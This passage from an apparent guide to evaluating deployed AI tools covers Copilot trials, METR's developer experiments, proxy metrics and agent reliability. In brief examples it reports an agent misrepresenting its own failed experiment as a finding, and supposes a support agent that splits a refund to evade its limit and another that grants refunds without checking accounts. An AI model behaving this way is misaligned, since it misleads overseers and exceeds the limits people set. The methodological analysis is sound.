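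It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. The department presents it as the time saved per day across the eight tasks, but it is the average of the estimates for the individual tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, although only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

The second evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is known for finding no clear gain in productivity. The department reported no robust evidence of a gain, but added that measuring productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. Its main evidence was 300 diaries in which users estimated how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. These estimates can't show whether the department got more done, so the result is much weaker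 than a finding that Copilot made no difference.

The department came close to running a randomised experiment. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, to make the users more representative. If it had also surveyed a random sample of the staff who had neither volunteered nor been picked, it could have measured the effect of giving Copilot to people who hadn't asked for it.

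In the third and largest trial, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations received Copilot licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. This figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose a time band, and there was no comparison group. The respondents were probably keener than other licence-holders, because only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while usage data show that about a fifth of all licence-holders were inactive in a typical month. If the other 12,885 had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes a day.

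Even honest users may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. In the diaries, users reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The Department for Business and Trade also had researchers watch people do set tasks. Those with Copilot took 25 minutes to analyse a spreadsheet, while those without it took less than 21 and gave more accurate answers. With only three people in each group, the test is weak evidence about Copilot itself, but it is a reason to check self-reported savings by timing tasks.

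### How a gain on a task gets lost

Speeding up one task shortens a job only in proportion to the share of time that task takes. At Alibaba, identifying the customer's problem took 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat. If the assistant had identified every problem instantly and changed nothing else, chats would have been less than 8% shorter. Workers may also have to contact a seller or get a solution approved, and a faster diagnosis doesn't speed up either step.

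A slow step elsewhere in the process can cancel out the whole gain. If the broadband company's support staff start diagnosing line faults twice as fast but its engineers can still visit only 40 homes a day, customers will wait just as long for a repair.

Some of the saved time goes into checking and extra work. Diary-keepers at the Department for Business and Trade estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 2 hours on each data analysis task. When the department counted time spent on unused outputs, and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, as a loss, the saving fell to 0.6 hours. For generating images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of 0.5 hours. Counting new tasks as a saving, as the unadjusted figures do, is clearly wrong if nobody would otherwise have spent time on them. But counting them as a loss may be too harsh, since notes of a meeting that nobody would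 otherwise have written up can be useful.

The value of the time that remains depends on what staff do with it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said they spent it on other work.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard looked for these gains by surveying about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development and teaching, and linking their answers to administrative data on pay and hours. Using difference-in-differences, they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week.

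This is strong evidence that chatbots had not noticeably changed Danish workers' pay or hours by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity. If workers produced more in the same hours for the same pay, their employers would have gained without any change in the records.

### When the AI or the comparison group changes

AI systems often change during a study. Suppose a tool saves each user 5 minutes a day for four weeks, then 15 minutes a day for the next four because the vendor has updated the model. If a randomised comparison group has worked without the tool throughout, the average effect of 10 minutes is correct but describes neither version. An evaluator who recorded the date of the update can report a result for each period, and the second result is more useful to anyone deciding whether to keep the tool. In a before-and-after study, the effect of the update would be hard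 to separate from the effects of everything else that changed that month.

The guidance recommends recording which model an organisation used and how, running quick tests early in the rollout, and repeating the full evaluation if the system changes substantially. It also warns evaluators to collect baseline data early, because software can reach everyone before the evaluators have measured anything.

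The comparison group may use AI too. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, a few weeks after it finished surveying the comparison group. If it had done so in January, it would have been comparing a better AI tool with a basic one. Staff may also use chatbots on their own phones without telling anyone. In the earlier example, if 10% of the staff who received no offer used a similar tool anyway, the offer would have raised use by only 30 percentage points. The effect on the people whose use the offer changed would then be 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40 minutes, instead of 30.

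AI can also affect people who don't use it. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions said that asking Copilot instead of colleagues had probably saved the colleagues time too. If each user saves 20 minutes and a colleague in the comparison group saves 5, the study will report a saving of 15 minutes, although the pair has saved 25. The study will instead overstate the saving, at 25 minutes rather than 15, if the user still saves 20 minutes but sends longer documents that take the colleague 5 extra minutes to read.

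The Department for Business and Trade asked six non-users about such effects. They had not seen colleagues with Copilot become more productive, but six people are too few to settle the question. An employer can avoid much of the problem by randomising whole teams that rarely work together. It can also measure the effect on colleagues directly by offering the tool to a quarter of the staff in some teams and three-quarters in others, then comparing the staff who were not offered it between the two sets of teams.

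## Check which people and tasks stayed in the experiment

Random assignment makes two groups alike, on average, when they are formed. It doesn't affect who entered the experiment, and people or tasks can still drop out afterwards.

Selection before random assignment changes whom the result describes. If the employees who like AI most refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, the result can be accurate for those who joined but understate the benefit to the whole company. Losing people or tasks after assignment, called attrition, can be worse because it can make the comparison between groups unfair. AI looks better than it is when failures are missing from the data, but in recent experiments with software developers, the missing cases have probably made it look worse than it is.

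### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

METR, which assesses what AI models can do, ran the best known of these experiments between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

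Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that would take up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers reported how long each task had taken, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

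Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across the 246 completed tasks, those where developers were allowed to use AI took 34% longer on the raw averages. The developers' forecasts showed that these tasks happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

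The developers knew their code well, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, which was 39 percentage points away from the measured result. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time both took.

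METR considers the evidence for this gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if AI had added only 2% to the time, the developers would still have been 22 points too optimistic. The slowdown is less certain to hold for other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics, and estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers on average. A single experiment cannot show how much effects vary between studies, so this estimate depends on how closely software development resembles medicine and economics in that respect.

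Attrition could also have affected the result, because developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and only 110 without. If a fair coin toss had assigned each of these 246 tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. But developers might also have abandoned more of the tasks they had to do without AI. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks.

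Later surveys have found far larger gains than any of METR's experiments. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the perception gap, reported the smallest increases in the value of their work. Self-reports can also change abruptly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The respondents or their expectations had probably changed, since the tools are unlikely to have become that much less useful.

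### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

| | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
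| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Some people reported this as an 18% boost to productivity, but Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that this was not METR's conclusion. The figure comes from only ten developers, and its interval includes zero. It is also a reduction in time, and taking 18% less time would mean doing 22% more work per hour, since 1 ÷ 0.82 is 1.22.

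Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. These developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

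After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the code, and does other work during the 40 minutes the agent runs. The recorded time is 60% shorter than by hand if the developer counts only the 20 minutes, but 20% longer if they count the full hour.

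METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. That is plausible, but it assumes the developers were right about which tasks AI would help with most, and the earlier experiment is a reason to doubt their judgment.

It is also unclear how much changed between the experiments. If the estimates of 19% more and 18% less were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, and the ten who did may have submitted different kinds of task. Better tools are the obvious explanation for the difference, but these changes may also have contributed. A fairer comparison would compare the ten developers' later results with their own early-2025 results.

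### Tasks that developers never submitted

A small saving on submitted tasks can hide a much larger one overall. Suppose a company's developers have 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take them without AI. They submit 60 hours' worth to an experiment, in which AI cuts the time by 4%. They withhold the other 40 hours' worth, on which AI would have cut the time by 50%. Then

average saving = (0.6 × 4%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 22.4%

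The experiment can correctly measure the 4% saving on the tasks that stayed in it, but it has no data on the 50% saving on the withheld tasks. If that saving were only 12%, the average across all tasks would be 7.2%. An evaluator who assumes only that AI would not have slowed the withheld tasks can say that the average is between 2.4% and 42.4%, since AI cannot save more than 100% of a task's time.

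The average also depends on how much work is missing, and METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks. If all developers had the same amount of work and 40% of them withheld a quarter of theirs, only 10% of the work would be missing. With the same savings of 4% on submitted work and 50% on withheld work, the average would be 8.6%. An evaluator could measure the missing share by asking developers to log every task, with a forecast, before they decide whether to submit it.

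*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (March 2026) is an independent reanalysis meant to estimate how different the missing tasks might be. It found an average time saving of 6% across the whole late-2025 sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. This suggests that the forecasts were of some use and that METR is right about the direction of the bias. But the author chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

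The highest estimated time saving for any individual developer was 25%. The author assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. These assumptions were meant to favour a high figure, but the result isn't an upper limit, because developers may have kept tasks with much larger savings out of the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two, for example, saves 90% of the time.

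### Tasks that developers never finished

When tasks go missing after random assignment, an evaluator can sometimes put bounds on the effect without guessing how long those tasks would have taken. The economist David Lee developed a method that does this by trimming results from the group with fewer missing tasks.

Suppose a coin toss assigns 100 tasks to each group, and developers finish 95 with AI and 85 without. The finished tasks take an average of 71.4 minutes with AI and 75 without, so AI seems to save about 5%. But the 95 probably include about ten tasks that developers would have abandoned without AI. Equivalent tasks are missing from the 85, so the comparison is unfair.

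Nobody knows which ten they are, so Lee's method calculates the result at both extremes. Suppose the ten quickest tasks with AI took 15 minutes on average, the ten slowest took 168, and the other 75 took 66.

| AI tasks included | Average with AI | Average without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 71.4 minutes | 75 minutes | 5% less time |
| Without the ten slowest | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 20% less time |
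| Without the ten quickest | 78 minutes | 75 minutes | 4% more time |

The effect therefore lies between 20% less time and 4% more. It is probably closer to 20% less time if the tasks that developers refuse to do without AI tend to be big ones that still take a long time with it.

The method assumes that assignment was random and that being allowed to use AI never causes a developer to abandon a task they would otherwise have finished. The second assumption could fail if an agent makes such a mess of the code that the developer gives up. The bounds also leave out the uncertainty from having only 200 tasks, so the full range should be wider.

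More importantly, the bounds cover only the tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. They exclude the ten tasks that got done only because AI was available, and AI may have been most valuable for those. Reporting the completion rates of 95% and 85% alongside the bounds would show that benefit. The method can't account for tasks that developers withheld, because those were never randomly assigned.

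### Other ways to measure the effect

METR has proposed six alternatives, each of which avoids some of these problems but has weaknesses of its own.

| Design | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and unfinished tasks | Costly, and a few intense days may not resemble normal work |
| Observing normal work | Nobody has to give up AI | No random comparison, and people use AI where they expect it to help |
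| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover any kind of work | People misjudge how long work would have taken without AI |
| Giving everyone the same task | Developers can't withhold tasks | Results may not apply to the work they normally do |
| Testing AI agents alone | No need to recruit developers for each test | Does not measure how much people gain |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |

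Higher pay would reduce refusals, but experiments become more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, METR pays $1,000 for a task that takes 20 hours without AI, compared with $100 if it takes two hours with AI.

METR (2026) explored what observation could offer by analysing 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff who used Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time each person had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

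METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because they leave out meetings and other work done without AI. In a small sample of one staff member's work, 47% of the estimated hours went to work they wouldn't have done without AI. The fastest person ran more than two agents at once on average, and METR notes that experiments in which developers do one task at a time could miss gains from working this way.

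The choice of tasks matters even if every measurement is accurate. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer writes four documents and makes four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code changes, so the engineer makes eight a day and still writes four documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain. The new day's work takes eight hours instead of the 12 it would have taken without AI, a 50% gain. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the increase in the *value* of the work should lie between the two.

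Developers may have chosen more of their tasks with AI in mind in the late-2025 experiment than in the early-2025 one. Cunningham (2025), writing while the later experiment was under way, pointed out that such changes make experiments from different dates hard to compare.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares the two models on only one task, and it can't show how much either model helps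 compared with working without AI.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Results about AI tools also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and count AI as able to handle it if a model succeeds half the time.

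Almost 17 months passed between the end of the early-2025 experiment and that estimate. At the new rate, the length of tasks models could handle would double about 4.6 times in that period, a roughly 25-fold increase. METR's older estimate, cited in January by METR (2026), was a doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That rate would give only a fivefold increase, but progress was already faster by then. METR (2026) reported that task length had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months.

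Developers still have to decide what to build, explain it and check the result, so a model that can handle tasks 25 times as long does not make them 25 times as productive. METR's estimates also come largely from software tasks that are easy to score, and there is no reliable way to convert the increase in task length into a new figure for time saved. Still, the 19% slowdown is now very weak evidence about current tools, and even the late-2025 results describe models from several doublings ago. The perception gap may last longer because it depends on people's judgment as well as on the model, but it may no longer be 39 points.

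Evaluators usually recruit for longer when they need a more precise answer. But at a rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task a model can handle more than triples in half a year. An employer that wants to know what its current tools do could instead run a trial for a few weeks and accept a less precise answer.

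## Test whether the metric shows the work was done properly

METR's experiments measured how long developers took to finish a task, but a shorter time is a gain only if the work is just as good. Most deployment studies depend on a proxy metric like this, which is easy to record and stands in for the result that matters. Companies count closed conversations because they can't easily see whether a customer's internet works, and merged code because it can take months to find out whether the code was any good.

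Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo, and admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already declined on treatment. Results published in 1991 showed that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though the surrogate had improved in every patient. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

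Irregular beats did predict death, but a drug could reduce them and still harm the heart in other ways, so it was a mistake to assume that it would also reduce deaths. Counting closed conversations can mislead in the same way. Before the broadband company bought its AI agent, a closed conversation was probably a good sign of a solved problem, because staff closed it after fixing the fault. Conversations with the agent can also close because it is so unhelpful that customers leave. A metric that worked before a company introduced AI may therefore stop working afterwards.

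A proxy gets worse once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the broadband company offers its support director a bonus for closures. The agent's closures then rise from 4,500 to 5,400 a month, perhaps because the director shortens the time before a silent chat ends, while the number of problems solved stays at 3,000. The closure rate rises from 75% to 90%, but the share of closed conversations that solved the problem falls from 67% to 56%.

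An evaluator can test whether the metric shows the work was done properly by checking a random sample of the cases it counts as successes. If 134 of 200 sampled customers confirm a week later that their problem is gone, the true share among all counted successes is probably between 60% and 74%. The company should repeat the check after it starts rewarding people based on the metric.

### Deflected or resolved

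Support departments usually count a contact as deflected if no human agent took part, and as resolved if the customer's problem was solved. A customer who gives up on a chatbot counts as deflected but not resolved.

Pereira and colleagues describe a communications technology company with a deflection rate of 82% and a resolution rate of 71%. The study's appendix defines the resolution rate for self-service as a share of deflected contacts, not of all contacts, so the 11-point difference between the rates is not the share of contacts that ended without either a human or a solution.

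| What the 71% could mean | Solved by the AI, per 100 contacts | Deflected but unsolved, per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all contacts that the AI solved | 71 | 11 |
| Share of deflected contacts that the AI solved | 58 | 24 |
| Share of all contacts that either the AI or a person solved | 53 to 71 | 11 to 29 |

To compare the two rates, a reader would also need to know who decided a problem was solved, how long they waited for the customer to come back, and whether both rates cover the same months and channels. The appendix makes the comparison more confusing by defining deflection as the share of inquiries "resolved by AI without human agent involvement".

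The company also cut support headcount by 32%, and "agent productivity", presumably that of its human staff, rose by at least 40%. If productivity means contacts per person, the remaining staff handle 0.68 × 1.4, or about 95%, as many contacts as before. If the AI deflects 82% of contacts and staff handle the other 18%, the total must have grown more than fivefold. Support volume was growing quickly, but a fivefold increase would be remarkable. The company may have measured productivity differently, or many of the deflected contacts may be questions that customers would never have taken to a human. In the second case, the 82% deflection rate greatly overstates how much work the AI took off the staff.

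The logistics company that automated its invoices knew more about the quality of its AI's work than a deflection rate would have shown. Its system was 85% accurate, and the president told the team that "80% is perfect for us" because he wanted immediate savings and an end to the backlog. Whether or not he was right, he knew roughly how much of the work was faulty when he decided.

### Twice as many code changes

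Software companies have a similar problem with pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main version. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the company-wide increase it caused.

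Developers do not seem to have gamed the target in the crudest way, by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. This is good evidence, though AI tools can write more lines than a job needs.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. This is reassuring about changes that break something quickly and obviously, but a revert rate misses a great deal:

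- Developers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it. By April 2026, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones.
- The share can fall while the number rises. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, but other changes grew faster.
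- When the researchers looked at individual developers, they counted the reverts each one made. If a colleague undid a developer's faulty code, the revert counted against the colleague.
- A defect that nobody has noticed yet causes no revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain.

People were also looking less closely for faults. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%, but it is unclear how well it catches the faults that human reviewers used to catch. If reviewers and users find fewer of the faults, the revert rate can stay flat while the code gets worse. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out some harm to quality.

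Merging may have become a weaker sign of quality. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Even good code may not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases grew far less than coding activity. The company in the study could learn more by tracing each outage to the change that caused it, and by having engineers review a random sample of changes from before and after the target without telling them which period each came from.

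### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests check what code does, but a project's maintainers also have to read it, extend it and deal with its side effects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An issue counts as solved if the model's code passes a set of automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests.

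That figure already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still about 24 points higher on average than the maintainers' scores, compared with 35 points without it.

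Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the issue despite passing the tests. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example in which the tests require a specific function name that a correct solution doesn't have to use, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote such tests to check one specific change, not every possible solution. METR had maintainers review rejected code for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one, so overly lenient tests were the bigger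 problem in its sample.

### Scoring 65% without finishing a task

Employers care whether they can use the finished work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models met its standard for contractors on one task, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it and Claude Fable 5.2 top Epoch's index of benchmarks.

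An average score can't show how many tasks a model finished. Suppose an employer sets ten tasks with 20 requirements each. A model that meets 13 requirements in every task scores 65% and finishes none of them. Another model that meets all 20 in six tasks, ten in a seventh and none in the rest also scores 65%, but finishes six.

The last few requirements may also be the hardest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests, in October, in which the leading models also averaged 65%. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who trusted that report would have been worse off than with no report, however many of the other requirements it met.

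Epoch's finding that no model met the standard on any task applies only to the tasks Epoch kept, not to everything its employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 11 tasks in the October round. By then, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

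An agent can get the right result without doing the work. Suppose the broadband company's agent receives 100 complaints about bills in a month and grants every refund without opening an account. If 80 of the bills were wrong, it makes the right decision 80% of the time. If only 40 of the next month's 100 are wrong, its score drops to 40%, although it has done the same thing. Checking whether it opened each account would have exposed the problem in the first month.

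In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that lets an organisation build such checks into its definition of success. An attempt succeeds only if the outcome is right *and* the agent met any requirements for the process. Their example is an audit of patient records, in which an agent might have to decide whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent has to establish the patient's normal blood readings, find the time of the scan, check later readings, look for existing kidney disease and cite its evidence. An agent that guessed could be right about many patients, but a hospital would have no reason to trust its answers about others.

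Process requirements can also be too strict. If an agent finds a better route to the right answer, counting that as a failure would measure only whether the agent followed the old procedure. Evaluators should require only the steps needed to trust the result, and write them down before seeing what the agent did.

Chatrath and colleagues also show that two agents with almost the same success rate can need very different amounts of supervision. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. That is almost 100 more audits in every 1,000 for a clinician to check.

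A likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. For example, two agents might each get 20 cases in 100 wrong, and a perfect reviewer might check the 25 cases in which each agent is least confident. If all of the first agent's mistakes are among its 25, the reviewer corrects every one. If the second agent's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the reviewer will find about five and miss about 15.

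### Agents that stop to ask

Completion rates penalise agents for asking questions, even when they should ask. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this incentive to carry on without asking "compliance bias". In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why.

Suppose 100 requests like this arrive at a company with two Sarahs, and the amount and reason are clear each time. An agent that picks a Sarah at random pays the right one about 50 times, for a completion rate of about 50%. If the test ends when an agent asks a question, an agent that always asks which Sarah to pay scores zero. In real use, that agent would complete all 100 requests after a short reply to each, while the agent that guesses would pay the wrong person about 50 times.

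Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that a guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong action and c is the cost of the interruption. If a question costs £2 of someone's time and recovering a wrong payment costs £100, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. A completion rate treats a wrong action and a question as equally bad, so guessing wins however small the chance of being right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that existing tests of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

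They argue that an agent should pause if it lacks information the next step requires, can't confirm something the step depends on, or has no approval for a commitment it is about to make. It should then identify what is missing and ask, run a single check, or hand the case to a person.

Rewarding every pause would be no better, because an agent could then score well by asking about everything. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that software enforcing justified pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. But it left only 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable, so it may have obstructed up to a quarter of legitimate work. An evaluator can measure both errors by deciding in advance which test cases call for a pause, then reporting separately how often the agent paused in those cases and in the others.

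### Twenty correct attempts in a row

An average success rate also doesn't show reliability, which is how consistently a system does a task correctly over repeated attempts and varied conditions. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 attempts in a row right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. The same calculation applies to a single job with 20 steps, all of which have to be right. To have a 95% chance of completing that job, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

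Errors are often not independent, and their pattern affects how easily people can manage them. Suppose a company receives 20 kinds of request in equal numbers. One agent fails at random on 5% of all requests. Another always succeeds on 19 kinds and always fails on the twentieth. Both average 95% success, but if the company tries each kind 20 times, the first agent will have a perfect record on only about seven kinds, and the second on 19. The second agent is much easier to use because the company can send the twentieth kind of request to its staff. Trying each kind once would not reliably distinguish the two agents.

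Rabanser and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and a robust one copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool. People can tell when a predictable agent is likely to be wrong, and a safe agent's mistakes do limited damage. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 14 models over 18 months and found that accuracy improved substantially but agents kept taking actions without the required authorisation. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become safe to leave unsupervised.

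### When imperfect work is good enough

Organisations can still be right to accept work that is often wrong. The logistics company receives more than 100,000 invoices a year, so an accuracy of 85% means errors in about 15,000 of them, if the figure refers to whole invoices. Its two remaining employees could correct those by handling 30 each per working day, but only if they knew which invoices were wrong. Otherwise, they would have to check all 100,000, or 200 each per day, with less than two and a half minutes for each.

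The company valued the system at more than $1 million. If that is a yearly saving before the cost of errors, it comes to about $10 per invoice. The system pays for itself as long as the average error costs less than $10 ÷ 0.15, or about $67. Most errors on a repair bill probably cost less than that to fix, but a few very expensive ones could push the average above $67. If one error in 1,000 cost $100,000, that alone would add $100 to the average.

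The AI system should be compared with the seven employees who did the work before, who also made mistakes. If they got 10% of invoices wrong, the system added only five percentage points of error, but if they got 1% wrong, it added 14.

Other companies in the same study had good reasons to set a higher standard. One executive said he could not run a campaign containing an error when it would reach millions of customers, and his company's system left about 20% of the work to people. A company can correct an invoice the following week, but it can't take back an advertisement that millions of people have already seen.

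Pereira and colleagues list recoverable errors among the features that successful agents shared. Their example is a missed security alert that someone catches later, but to catch it, someone has to look for it. At one technology services company they studied, an AI system raised the number of security alerts processed from 1,500 to 40,000 a month, while the staff needed fell from six to the equivalent of one and a half. Most of the original alerts were false alarms, and the number processed is only a proxy for the number of attacks stopped. If 40 of the 40,000 alerts were real attacks, a system that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all 40. A random sample of 1,000 dismissed alerts would contain only about one of them, so the company would learn more by staging harmless attacks and counting how many the system passed to an analyst.

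## Count misbehaviour in deployed models

Like missed security alerts, a model's misbehaviour is hard to count, because a record of incidents contains only the ones somebody noticed. Suppose the broadband company's agent handles 60,000 conversations in ten months, and the company records 12 in which the agent broke a rule, for example by splitting a refund to stay under its £50 limit. That is 0.02% of conversations. But if the company notices only one violation in ten, the 12 records imply about 120 violations, and the rate is ten times as high:

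rate = recorded incidents ÷ (detection probability × exposure) = 12 ÷ (0.1 × 60,000) = 0.2%

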